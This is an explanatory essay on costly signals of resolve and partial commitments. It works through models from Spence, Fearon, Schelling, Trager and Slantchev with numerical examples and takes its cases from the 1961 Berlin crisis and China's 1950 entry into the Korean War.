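# Costly signals of commitment: when a partial sacrifice shows resolve and when it shows weakness

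## What it means to signal resolve at a cost

A costly signal is an action that shows observers how determined an actor is, because a less determined actor would not find it worthwhile. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how job applicants convince employers of their ability. International relations scholars then used it to explain how governments convince rivals and allies that they will fight or keep a promise. In the simplest models, an actor either makes the full sacrifice or makes none. Real actors often make part of it. For example, a government sends some of its available troops, a central bank spends some of its reserves defending a currency, or an AI company halts some of its training runs. Such an actor has shown that it is willing to give up something but reluctant to give up more, and observers have to decide which of the two matters.

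Suppose a government defending an ally could send a division of ten thousand soldiers or more, but instead sends a battalion of perhaps a thousand. The ally's enemy may conclude that the government cares about the ally, since troops cost money and sending them puts lives at risk. It may just as easily conclude that the government does not care enough to send the division.

The United States took a step of this sort in Berlin in 1961. On 13 August East Germany closed the border between the Soviet and Western sectors of the city and began building what became the Wall. Four days later President Kennedy decided to reinforce the American garrison in West Berlin with one battle group of 1,500 to 1,800 men, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published record. Willy Brandt, the city's mayor, had asked for a visible reinforcement in his *Letter from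 Willy Brandt to John F. Kennedy* (1961). A dispatch in *Britain and the Berlin Crisis, 1961*, a collection of British government papers, shows that the men came from American forces already in Germany. They joined 4,300 soldiers in the city. The U.S. Army's *Tensions ran high at Checkpoint Charlie in 1961* reports that by October the United States had added almost 120,000 reservists to its active army, including two National Guard divisions, so the battle group was a small part of what the country could muster.

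### Why assurances persuade so little

America could have simply told Moscow that it would fight for West Berlin, but a government with no intention of fighting would have said the same. The political scientist James Fearon made this point precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, one state decides how much of a disputed territory to seize without knowing whether a second state would go to war over it. Before the seizure, the second state may announce, at no cost, what it would fight for. If tough announcements led the first state to take less, the second would always make the toughest one, however little it meant to fight. The first state can work this out, so it learns nothing from the announcement and seizes as much as it would have without one.

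Fearon's historical example is from July 1914. On the 21st, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Words can sometimes convey resolve. Fearon allows that states that deal with each other often enough can build a reputation that makes their statements credible. Robert Trager goes further in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, arguing that a threat can be informative even when making it has no direct cost, because it changes how the other state sees the one making it. That change is dangerous, and only a sufficiently resolved state will accept the risk. Without something to deter less resolved states from making the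 same threat, an observer could not tell them from resolved ones.

### Two kinds of worker

Some terms from game theory help explain how a cost can signal resolve. A sender's *type* is what it privately knows about itself and the observer would like to know. The observer starts with a *prior belief*, a probability for each type. After seeing what the sender does, the observer *updates*, revising those probabilities according to how likely each type was to act that way.

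The standard illustration comes from economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which describes an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is. Suppose half the applicants will produce goods worth 1 and the other half goods worth 2. Both groups can acquire education, which in this model teaches them nothing useful. Counting money, time and effort together, a quantity *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker only *y*/2.

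Now suppose the employer believes that workers with at least a threshold amount of education, *y*\*, are worth 2 and that all others are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Workers will get either no education or exactly *y*\*, since any other amount adds cost without raising their wage. Each worker compares a wage of 1 without education with a wage of 2 minus the cost of reaching the threshold. Less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, so the threshold must be above 1. More productive workers get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so the threshold must be below 2. The employer's belief is therefore correct only when 1 < *y*\* < 2.

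| Threshold | Less productive worker's wage net of cost | More productive worker's wage net of cost | Who studies, given a wage of 1 without education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

At a threshold of 1.5, the types behave differently, the employer identifies each correctly, and nobody has a reason to change their behavior. Economists call this stable pattern a *separating equilibrium*. At 0.5, everyone studies, and the employer soon finds that half of the people earning the higher wage are not worth it. The signal must be worth its cost to only one type. A large cost does not guarantee this, because the employer could never use education to tell the types apart if it were equally costly for both.

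In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types act alike, so the observer learns nothing about which type it faces. Spence's model has these too. Suppose the employer treats a lack of education as uninformative and pays uneducated workers the average, 1.5. If the education threshold is still 1.5, a more productive worker who studied would net only 1.25, so nobody studies. The costs and threshold are the same as in the separating case, and only the employer's interpretation of a lack of education has changed. In another pooling equilibrium, everyone buys a little education, less than 0.5 in this example, because the employer would take its absence as a bad sign, but the employer learns nothing from it because everyone has it.

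A larger sacrifice is not always more informative. In the model, once the threshold is high enough to separate the types of worker, raising it further only places a greater burden on the productive ones. A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1.

Where the threshold lies between 1 and 2 also depends on what employers expect. Spence imagined a market in which men and women have the same abilities and the same costs, but employers have settled on a threshold of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. A man with 1.2 units of education would then pass for highly productive, but a woman with the same amount would not, because hers would be only a partial signal. Since no woman in that equilibrium would choose to stop at 1.2, employers would never find out whether they were right about women who did. People can therefore interpret a partial signal based on an expectation they have never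 tested.

A costly signal can also fail because it isn't available in the right size. Spence considered a case where education comes only in lumps of one unit or three. Three units cost a productive worker more than the higher wage brings in, while one unit costs little enough that less productive workers would get it too. Signalling fails even though education costs productive workers less, as signalling requires. A government that can send only a token force or a ruinously large one may be in the same position.

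### Resolve, capability and two ways of paying

In the disputes discussed in the rest of the argument, the hidden quality is usually *resolve*, which is how much an actor is willing to bear rather than give way on an issue or, for a promise of restraint, how much it will bear to keep the promise. Resolve differs from capability, the means an actor has. Fearon treats both as things a state may know about itself and conceal, since both affect whether it would choose war, but an observer can be certain of one and unsure of the other. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) wrote that nobody doubts American troops are available to defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they could be counted on to defend France. He concluded that deterrence is about intentions, while military planners traditionally focus on what an enemy is able to do.

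A small step is hard to interpret because it may reflect a state's means or its resolve. A poor state that sends a battalion may have nothing else to send. When a rich state sends the same battalion, poverty can't be the reason, so the observer looks to resolve for an explanation. But the rich state's battalion is also weaker evidence that it cares, because it can easily afford the expense. Spence noted that education might be less costly for people with one kind of ability but not for people with another, in which case it could signal only the first kind. Likewise, if any wealthy government can easily send soldiers and money, whether or not it is resolved, sending them is evidence of wealth rather than resolve.

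The timing of the cost also matters. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. The sender incurs a *sunk cost* when it sends the signal and cannot recover it, whatever it does later; Spence's education is an example. A *tied-hands cost* arises later, and only if the sender fails to do what it said. A president who vows on television to defend an ally loses almost nothing that evening, but voters may punish him if the ally is attacked and he does not defend it. Most real steps involve some of each, as Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*: mobilising an army uses up money at once and also makes a later retreat more embarrassing. Sending the Berlin battle group used fuel and transport that Washington could not get back, and abandoning those men under attack would have done it much greater damage. Tripwire forces, which are too small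 to stop an attack but placed so that attacking them would probably bring in a larger force, rely mainly on tied-hands costs.

### Changing what one will want

A tied-hands cost, unlike education in Spence's model, changes what the sender will prefer to do when the moment comes. Schelling's example is burning a bridge. An enemy may keep advancing because he expects the defenders to run once he is close enough. If they burn the bridge behind them, they have no choice but to fight, and he has to take that into account largely regardless of how brave they were beforehand.

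In the strict sense, *commitment* changes what one will later want or be able to do, while *signalling* reveals what one already wants. Schelling interpreted the US Congress's 1955 resolution on Formosa (Taiwan) as a commitment because, together with a military agreement, it strengthened the American obligation by making retreat so damaging to the country's prestige. He wrote that the United States gives up options "not just to display our intentions but to adopt those intentions".

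According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often confused the two mechanisms until Fearon's 1997 work separated them. One act can involve both. Burning a bridge prevents retreat, and it also suggests that the person intended to stay, since someone hoping to run away would be unlikely to burn it.

If a partial commitment is big enough to bind the sender, the enemy no longer has to wonder how resolved the sender was to begin with. If it leaves a way out, the enemy has to guess whether the sender will use it, and that guess depends on what the step revealed about the sender's resolve. Schelling thought that the Soviet leaders had probably made such a guess about Berlin. The Western powers had troops in the western sectors and could not gracefully withdraw them. Their obligation to the city as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up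 they were able to interpret it as not requiring force. Kennedy took much the same view in his reply to Brandt of 18 August, writing that the border closing reflected a decision that only war could reverse. The battle group strengthened the American commitment to the western sectors, which was already firm, but did not clarify the obligation to the whole city.

Dan Reiter criticizes Schelling's account in *Introduction* (2025). He argues that governments generally avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they prefer flexible commitments to binding ones. If he is right, even resolved governments ordinarily make partial commitments, and an observer who treats every such commitment as a sign of weak resolve will often be wrong.

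### Three comparisons

Whether a partial commitment looks strong depends on what the observer compares it with. That could be what people believed before, doing nothing, or the fuller commitment, meaning the larger step the sender could have taken for the same purpose but did not.

The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962* shows Kennedy's advisers arguing along the last two of these lines in the days after the border closed. On 14 August American officials discussing a ban on East German travel warned that the Soviets would take it for weakness if the West only protested. The same day McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, objected to the ban because he doubted the wisdom of "little actions in reprisal against this big one". The officials were comparing a small step with doing nothing, while Bundy was comparing it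 with the provocation, next to which it looked feeble. A day later Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had reservations about reinforcing the garrison merely as a gesture.

The invented numbers below show how the comparisons can give different results. In both situations, an enemy thinks a government is equally likely to be resolved or irresolute, and knows how often each type chooses each step. In the first, resolved governments mostly send a division. In the second, they often consider a battalion enough, and irresolute governments mostly send no troops.

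| | Division | Battalion | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First situation:** resolved governments choose it | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Irresolute governments choose it | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Enemy's belief, afterwards, that the government is resolved | 93% | 33% | 15% |
| **Second situation:** resolved governments choose it | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Irresolute governments choose it | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Enemy's belief, afterwards, that the government is resolved | 89% | 71% | 12% |

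In both situations, sending the battalion makes the government look more resolved than sending nothing and less resolved than sending the division. But compared with the prior belief of 50 per cent, the battalion makes resolve seem less likely in the first situation and more likely in the second. A step is evidence of resolve only if resolved governments are more likely than irresolute ones to choose exactly that step. Its cost matters only because it affects which governments choose it.

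A partial step is also not always better than inaction. A strong state may hide its strength before a war to surprise its opponent, so Slantchev concludes in *Feigning Weakness* that the absence of a costly signal does not clearly prove weakness. If enough resolved governments stay silent for such reasons, sending a token force can leave an observer more doubtful of a government's resolve than silence would.

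The comparison with the fuller commitment is the easiest to get wrong, because the observer has to know that the sender could have taken the larger step and have some idea why it didn't. Schelling's example is Korea. Early in 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter that excluded South Korea, but added that other obligations, above all those to the United Nations, would cover such a country. This was a stronger commitment than saying nothing, but much weaker than including South Korea in the perimeter. The United States nevertheless went to war when South Korea was invaded that June. Schelling suspected that whoever decided on the invasion had taken Acheson's assurance as a sign of weak commitment, although he knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced them.

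## Why a half-sized commitment can reveal weakness

Schelling's suspicion about Acheson's speech has precedents in older military thought. The historian Alfred Vagts warned governments against staging a show of force too small for its purpose, citing Benjamin Disraeli and Winston Churchill. Schelling repeated the warning in 1966, writing that an inadequate demonstration "signals the opposite of stern intent" (quoted in Quek).

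If Vagts was right, a small demonstration can do worse than fail to impress, because a government that sends two warships when its rival expected ten can look less determined than if it had sent none.

In his 1997 article, Fearon conjectured that a sender that chooses a half-hearted signal may be showing that its resolve is too low to support a larger one. Whether the signal shows this depends on what a resolved sender would have done, and Fearon's model of sunk-cost signals is a good way to work that out.

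### Fearon's sunk-cost game

A defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as a province. The defender knows how much it values what it holds, a number *v*. The challenger knows only how likely each value of *v* is, and the defender does not know how much the challenger values the prize. Quek sets out the following moves in the supplement to his article.

1. The defender chooses a signal of size *m*, which may be zero, and pays for it. The challenger sees how much it paid.
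2. The challenger decides whether to challenge. If it does not, the game ends and the defender keeps what it has, which leaves it with *v* − *m*.
3. If the challenger does challenge, the defender either yields or fights. Yielding leaves it with −*m*. Fighting succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, so on average it leaves the defender with *pv* − *c* − *m*.

The defender loses *m* in every outcome, so once challenged, it fights if *pv* is greater than *c*, no matter how much it spent on the signal. The signal can't make the defender more willing to fight, so it can deter only by changing what the challenger believes about *v*.

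A half-sized commitment can reveal weakness because deterrence is worth more to some defenders than to others. Unlike the workers in Spence's job market, all defenders make the same sacrifice to send a signal of a given size, but a defender that values the province highly gains more from being left alone, so it will sacrifice more to achieve that.

Fearon's main result is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, meaning that they do not make a sacrifice to signal resolve and then give way when challenged. To see why, suppose that some defenders who would yield make the same sacrifice as defenders who would fight. The challenger cannot tell them apart, so it will challenge if it wants the province badly enough. Defenders who would fight therefore have a reason to sacrifice slightly more, since this would deter more challengers, provided challengers take the larger sacrifice as a sign that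 the defender would fight. Because these defenders also gain more from deterrence than the bluffers do, they can keep increasing the sacrifice until the bluffers stop matching it. The sacrifice stops growing when a defender on the border between fighting and yielding would gain nothing by making it.

A defender who would yield has no use for a smaller signal either, because it would deter nobody if only such defenders sent it. In equilibrium, defenders therefore send either the full signal or none, and half-sized signals do not occur. A challenger who sees one has no earlier cases to judge it by.

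Leaders sometimes bluff, although the reasoning in Fearon's model rules it out. Fearon called it a puzzle that this reasoning, which seems plausible, does not apply in every actual case.

### One signal, then two

To examine the conjecture, suppose the value *v* that the defender places on winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The defender has an even chance of winning a war and loses 2 by fighting, whatever the outcome. It will fight if half of *v* is more than 2, so defenders with values above 4 fight and the rest yield. Before seeing any signal, the challenger thinks it 60 per cent likely that the defender would fight.

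Suppose the challenger gains 7 if the defender yields and loses 3, on average, if the defender fights. The challenger breaks even when the chance of a fight is 70 per cent, since 0.3 × 7 and 0.7 × 3 are both 2.1. It holds off if it thinks a fight is at least that likely. At 60 per cent it challenges, because it expects an average gain of 1.

Now give the defender one signal, which costs 2. The table shows what four defenders would be left with in different circumstances.

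| Value of the issue to the defender | No signal, then challenged | Signal of 2, not challenged | Signal of 2, then challenged | Signal of 4, not challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 5 |

If a signal of 2 deters, every defender with a value above 2 will send it. Those values run from 2 to 10, and the defenders who would fight have values from 4 to 10, which is three quarters of that range. A challenger who sees the signal therefore thinks a fight is 75 per cent likely and holds off, as the defenders expected. Defenders with values below 2 send no signal, and the challenger challenges them all because it knows that none of them would fight.

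A quarter of the defenders who send the signal are bluffing, which seems to contradict Fearon's result. Bluffing is possible here because the example leaves out a feature of his game, the defender's uncertainty about how much the challenger wants the province. The defender in this example knows that the challenger will back down if it is at least 70 per cent sure the defender is resolved. The signal already makes the challenger 75 per cent sure, so a resolved defender has no reason to sacrifice more to make it certain. A resolved defender would have a reason to do so if it were unsure how much the challenger wanted the province.

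Suppose next that the defender can also send a signal that costs 4. There are now two equilibria. In the lenient one, nothing changes, because the signal that costs 2 still deters and nobody has a reason to send the costlier one.

In the strict equilibrium, defenders with values above 4 send the signal of 4 and all others send nothing. The table shows that no defender can do better by switching, given that a signal of 2 would provoke a challenge. The defender with a value of 6 gets 2 from sending the large signal, compared with 1 from staying silent and −1 from sending the small signal. The defender with a value of 3 would lose by sending either signal, so it stays silent. Every defender who sends the large signal would fight, so the challenger leaves them alone.

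The strict equilibrium depends on what the challenger would think if it saw a signal of 2. Under Fearon's conjecture, it would suppose that only defenders who value the province at between 2 and 4 would stop there, because they would sacrifice 2 to keep it but not 4. A challenger that supposes this concludes that the defender will certainly yield. Before the signal, it thought the defender had a 60 per cent chance of fighting, so the half-sized signal has made the defender look weaker, as Vagts warned.

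The challenger may not judge the defender so harshly, however. A small signal could improve the defender's reputation by raising the challenger's estimate to 65 per cent, but the defender would still be challenged because the threshold is 70. An attack after a half-measure therefore does not by itself show that the half-measure made things worse.

The challenger also does better in the strict equilibrium. It wins 7 from every defender who sends nothing, and 40 per cent of defenders send nothing, compared with 20 per cent in the lenient equilibrium, so its average gain is 2.8 instead of 1.4. Resolved defenders each spend 2 more than in the lenient equilibrium. An adversary who can choose which standard people expect it to apply therefore has a motive to dismiss small steps, even if they privately impress it.

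### What an unexpected signal should be taken to mean

Nobody sends a signal of 2 in the strict equilibrium, so the challenger can't infer what it means from how often each type sends it. Spence's employers faced the same problem with women who stopped at 1.2 units of education. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives no answer when the evidence had a probability of zero. Game theorists have therefore proposed *refinements*, extra rules about what an observer may reasonably believe after an unexpected move.

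Many of the rules draw on forward induction, the idea that an observer who sees an unexpected move should treat it as deliberate and ask what the person making it could have hoped to gain. In the example, a defender with a value of 1 could not have hoped to gain by paying 2. A defender with a value of 3 could have, if it hoped that 2 would be enough, and so could a defender with a value of 9 that hoped to save money.

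The best-known refinement is the *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) divides it into two steps. The first is to find the types that could benefit from the unexpected signal if the observer gave the most favourable reasonable response. The second is to assume that only those types would send it and consider the worst response they could then reasonably receive. If some type would still be better off sending the signal, the equilibrium fails.

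The criterion rules out an equilibrium described in *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), in which two types of borrower both offer an investor 50 per cent interest and receive 0.2 units of money. The more dependable type repays and is left with 0.1, while the other reneges and is left with 0.3. If a borrower instead offered slightly under 20 per cent, the type that reneges would end up with less than 0.3 whatever the investor believed, but the dependable type could end up with more than 0.1. The investor has to conclude that the low offer came from the dependable type, so offering less is evidence of strength in this case.

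The criterion rules out much less when applied to the strict equilibrium. It excludes only defenders with values below 2, who would lose by sending the small signal even if it worked, while all others could benefit. The challenger may therefore still believe that it faces a defender with a value of 3 and go ahead, so the equilibrium satisfies the criterion.

However, the strict equilibrium holds only if the challenger believes that defenders who would yield are especially likely to stop at 2. A challenger that ruled out values below 2 but left its other beliefs unchanged would put the chance of a fight at 75 per cent and would not challenge.

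A stronger refinement called D1, from work by Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel in 1987, compares how easily each type could be tempted into the unexpected move. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) defines it as requiring the observer to rule out any type if some other type would gain from the move under a wider range of beliefs. *From Doubt to Devotion* (2023), which studies sellers who offer buyers a trial, calls the intuitive criterion the weaker of the two but gives a condition under which both select the same equilibrium payoffs.

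In the example, one can measure how tempted each defender is to risk a signal of 2 by the minimum chance of being left alone that it would need. A defender with a value of 3 would lose only the 2 it puts into the signal, and needs a chance of at least 67 per cent. With a value of 6 it needs 60 per cent, and with a value of 9 it needs 69, since it would be giving up the safety that the larger signal provides. The most easily tempted defender has a value of exactly 4 and needs only 50 per cent.

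That defender is the only one indifferent between fighting and yielding, so under D1 the challenger can infer whom it is probably facing but not what that defender will do. The strict equilibrium survives if the challenger expects that defender to yield. The lenient equilibrium survives both refinements because no defender could gain from sacrificing 4 when 2 already works.

*Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* contains a similar gap. In its model, an elite either provides a public good or keeps the money, and citizens try to judge the elite's type. D1 attributes an unexpected provision to the higher of the two types when no elite is expected to provide, but it does not determine which type citizens should infer from a refusal when every elite is expected to provide.

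Joseph Farrell devised a further test for statements that cost nothing, and the same idea lets us choose between the two equilibria here. Suppose the defender pays 2 and announces, "My value is above 2." If the challenger believed this, it would put the chance of a fight at 75 per cent and hold off. The defenders who would gain from this are exactly those with values above 2, so any defender with a reason to make the announcement would be telling the truth. A challenger who accepts this reasoning has to abandon the strict equilibrium.

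The answer changes if the challenger is harder to deter. Suppose it holds off only when it thinks a fight is at least 80 per cent likely. Even if it believed the announcement, it would put the chance of a fight at only 75 per cent, so it would challenge, and the defender would have wasted its money. The lenient equilibrium no longer exists, and the strict one passes the test. So even for an observer who draws every inference in the sender's favour, the small step is adequate evidence only if enough of the defenders who can afford it would also fight.

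These rules narrow down what a careful reasoner could believe, but none of them describes how people actually think. In the example, the two standard rules don't settle whether a signal of 2 looks strong or weak. That depends on what the challenger expects a resolved defender to send, and on whether the defender knows what the challenger expects.

### Modest demands

A state can also show less than full resolve by asking for less than it might have. Stating a demand does not itself harm a state, and for that reason demands convey no information in Fearon's 1995 model. Trager showed in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013) that demands can convey information if asking for too much could leave a state with a worse settlement than it would otherwise have had.

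In his main model, one state makes a demand, and the other, the target, offers a small, moderate or large concession. The first state then accepts the offer or goes to war. Each state can be one of three types. The least resolved type of the first state would accept even the small concession, the middling type would fight unless offered at least the moderate one, and the most resolved type would fight unless offered the large one. The least resolved type of target would make the large concession to avoid war, the middling type would go no further than the moderate one, and the most resolved type would make only the small one.

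When both sides are unlikely to be the least resolved type, there is an equilibrium in which only the most resolved states make the large demand, while the middling and least resolved types make the moderate one. A target that hears a moderate demand can therefore rule out the most resolved type, and it becomes more confident that the other state would accept a small concession. If the target began by thinking the three types 30, 40 and 30 per cent likely, from least to most resolved, it now sees a 43 per cent chance that the other state would accept a small concession.

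The less resolved states know that asking for less makes them look weaker, but they do it because the large demand would probably get them less. In a simulation that Trager reports, 60 per cent of targets would make at least the moderate concession, but only 20 per cent would make the large one. Whichever of the two the least resolved state demands, it falls back on the small concession if the target refuses. On Trager's scale for this state's preferences, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the moderate demand is worth about 0.83 and the large one about 0.80.

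A modest demand does not always make a state look weak. If the target is more likely to concede everything, the least resolved states may join the most resolved in gambling on the large demand. Only moderately resolved states then make the modest demand, so the target learns that it must offer that much to avoid a war but need not offer more. Trager doubts that this happens often, because states that would never fight would have to be keener on the gamble than states that would, and he sees no general reason why they should be. He also proves that if targets are unlikely enough to make the large concession, and states don't choose their demands at random, then whenever demands convey information, a modest one signals weakness.

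In these models, the size of a demand can reveal resolve only if two conditions hold. First, both sides must share in the benefit of avoiding war. If a state admitted to wanting a compromise and the target could then offer it just enough to make it indifferent to fighting, the state would gain nothing from the admission. Second, the large demand must be less likely to succeed than the moderate one, even when the target believes the state would fight for it. Otherwise every state would make the large demand.

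Trager uses the Gulf War as an example of a state passing up a compromise. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days for the city and seven for the rest, which would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon much of its equipment. Accepting Iraq's timetable would have made a withdrawal without a ground war much more likely. Iraq could infer from the refusal that the United States would fight for its faster timetable.

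Diplomats have also drawn the reverse inference. In 1870, after Prussian forces had captured Napoleon III, France asked several foreign powers to open peace negotiations and listed concessions it was willing to make. The British ambassador concluded that France would yield almost anything short of territory. In 1912, the British ambassador to Austria noticed that Austria had softened its position on the Sanjak of Novibazar, a district in the Balkans, and supposed it would bargain away all its claims there.

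These cases show that experienced diplomats reasoned as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that the diplomats were right, because Trager chose them as illustrations, most record the opinions of British onlookers rather than those of the adversary, and the ambassador in 1870 could see that France was in trouble without a list of concessions.

### The inference in four premises

Fearon's conjecture can be written out as an argument that applies to troops, money or promises.

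1. The sender could have taken the fuller step.
2. The observer knew that it could.
3. A resolved sender would have gained by taking the fuller step, and an irresolute one would not.
4. Nothing other than low resolve explains why the sender stopped short.

If all four hold, the observer should conclude that the sender is probably irresolute. This is a demanding requirement, because an observer who is independently 80 per cent sure of each should be only 41 per cent sure of all four. If any of them fails, the partial commitment still does not prove strength, and the observer has to go back to asking how often resolved and irresolute senders take a step of that size.

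The first premise concerns the sender's means. When the defender in the example could spend only 2, spending 2 was enough. Adding the option of spending 4 made possible the strict equilibrium, in which observers suspect anyone who stops at 2, even though spending 2 costs the sender as much as before. When a sender's means grow, a step that once satisfied observers may no longer do so.

Observers can also be mistaken about those means, which is why the second premise is separate. If the challenger wrongly believes that the defender could have spent 4, it may see weakness in a defender that did all it could. A defender that really was holding back will escape suspicion if the challenger does not know of the larger option. Quek, who tested Fearon's conjecture experimentally, made sure this premise held by showing participants the whole scale of possible costs, which governments and companies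 seldom publish.

The third premise is true in the strict equilibrium but not in the lenient one. In the strict equilibrium, a defender with a value of 9 keeps 5 by sending the large signal and would keep only 0.5 by sending the small one and having to fight. In the lenient equilibrium, the same defender keeps 7 by sending the small signal and would keep only 5 by sending the large one. An observer therefore can't tell whether the premise is true by studying the sender alone. The observer also has to know what the sender thought would be enough, which depends on the sender's guess about the observer's standard.

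A defender can misjudge how large a signal it needs to send. Suppose that a defender with a value of 9 believes that 2 will deter, while the challenger distrusts anyone who spends less than 4. The defender sends the small signal, and the challenger, reasoning correctly from its own expectations, mistakes a resolved defender for a weak one. The defender fights, and the challenger loses 3. Had the defender spent 4, the challenger would have avoided the war, and the defender would have ended up with 5 instead of 0.5.

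The second half of the third premise also matters, because if the fuller step were easy enough that irresolute senders wanted to take it too, declining it would not single them out. For example, if any government would issue a statement of support for an ally, a government that fails to issue one may have overlooked it.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check. An observer can often find out how many soldiers or how much money a sender had, but it can't rule out every other explanation without knowing the sender's reasons, which the sender usually keeps private. Slantchev's strong state, which hides its strength to surprise an enemy, violates this premise because it holds back when it intends to fight.

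## Reasons a resolved actor may hold back

A state that may have to fight wants its opponent to think it strong, because the opponent may then give way without a war. But if war comes anyway, the state will do better against an opponent that thought it weak and prepared too little. Slantchev modeled this tradeoff to explain why China gave the United States so little sign in 1950 that it was about to enter the Korean War.

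### China and the 38th parallel

By late September 1950 the North Korean army, which had invaded the South in June, could no longer put up organised resistance. The American-led UN forces had planned to stop at the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. They now had a chance to continue north and unify the country, and the main uncertainty was whether China would fight to prevent it.

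China did issue warnings. On 3 October its foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, spoke to the Indian ambassador, K.M. Panikkar. Two days later Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that Zhou had threatened to send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. According to an archive's summary of the History and Public Policy Program's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), however, China would "take charge of the issue" if the Americans crossed, which could mean something short of war.

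American officials had grounds for doubting that China would act. In a telegram of 29 September (U.S. State Department, 1950), an official abroad wrote that China had already missed the logical moment to intervene, when UN forces were struggling to hold a small area around Pusan and a large Chinese force could have decided the war. The official thought Beijing was probably bluffing, but still asked for any further information about its attitude. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) reports that many American officials called the threat a bluff or doubted that it would lead to open military action, even as the signals grew more ominous.

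Slantchev points out that China had not sent significant numbers of troops into Korea, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had also sent its warnings through a diplomatic channel it knew the Americans distrusted, and had weakened its demand by agreeing that South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel. He concludes that Washington was justified in reading this as a lack of resolve, since a resolved China could have taken costly steps and expected them to work.

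The reading was nevertheless badly wrong. Chinese divisions began crossing into Korea in mid-October, and according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, more than two thirds of the first force had been in Manchuria, near the border, since July. The troops took roundabout mountain roads and hid their equipment during the day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. In late November MacArthur's command estimated that its more than 440,000 UN troops faced at most 70,000 Chinese, when there were over 300,000. On 24 November MacArthur launched an offensive that was supposed to bring the soldiers home by Christmas, but it collapsed under the Chinese counterattack.

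Schelling found it hard to explain why China entered the Korean War secretly. If China had wanted to keep UN forces away from its border, a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded them to stop around Pyongyang. Slantchev argues that showing the army would have put it in danger. UN aircraft could have destroyed much of it before it fought, and a forewarned United States might have sent more forces. Secrecy therefore improved China's chances of doing well in a war but reduced its chances of preventing one.

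### Asking for less in order to surprise

In Slantchev's model, one country demands a share of something valuable, and its opponent either accepts or goes to war. An opponent that chooses war can first pay to arm. Only the country making the demand knows whether it is strong or weak.

These numbers are invented to fit the model. The prize is worth 100. A strong country wins 90 per cent of wars against an unprepared opponent and 60 per cent against a prepared one. A weak country wins 30 and 20 per cent respectively. Each side gives up 5 by fighting, and the opponent gives up another 15 by arming. Arming raises the opponent's chance of winning by 30 points against a strong country but only 10 against a weak one, so it benefits the opponent only if the country is more than 25 per cent likely to be strong.

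Suppose the opponent initially puts that probability at 40 per cent. In one equilibrium, a weak country always demands 50, while a strong one demands 80 half the time and 50 otherwise.

| | Demand of 50 | Demand of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opponent rejects it | 20% | 92% |
| Opponent arms before fighting | No | Yes |
| Average result for a strong country | 57 | 57 |
| Average result for a weak country | 45 | 20 |

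The larger demand proves that the country is strong, because a weak country would lose too much by making it. But it usually leads to war with an opponent that has prepared. The smaller demand brings a strong country worse terms and a one-in-five chance of a war it will probably win. On average, the two demands are equally good for a strong country, so it is willing to make either.

After a demand of 50, the opponent lowers its estimate of the chance that the country is strong from 40 to 25 per cent, just low enough that it does not arm. The modest demand is evidence of weakness, but an opponent that took it as proof would be wrong a quarter of the time.

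Slantchev finds that countries feign weakness less often when surprise is worth more. If a strong country could win 95 per cent of wars against an unprepared opponent, rather than 90 per cent, it would feign weakness by making the smaller demand only 37.5 per cent of the time. The opponent has more to fear from being caught unprepared, so it arms on weaker suspicion and is harder to fool. Feints become more common when arming is expensive, because the opponent then tolerates more risk.

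Slantchev extends the explanation beyond tactical surprise to any threat that might prompt the other side to take precautions that would make the threat less effective if carried out. A secret defensive alliance, for instance, cannot deter anyone who does not know about it, but announcing it could lead the enemy to arm or find allies of its own. A state that expects a war may therefore prefer to keep its ally hidden.

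### How far concealment explains the Chinese case

The model has other equilibria, including one in which a strong country always reveals itself. Slantchev prefers the one with feints partly because the country making the demand does better in it, but that doesn't guarantee that people will play it. He also built a second version in which both sides choose how hard to fight. In that version, he could not produce a feint when a strong country would rather fight than accept the modest terms, although he suspects this is because of the particular formula he used for the outcome of war.

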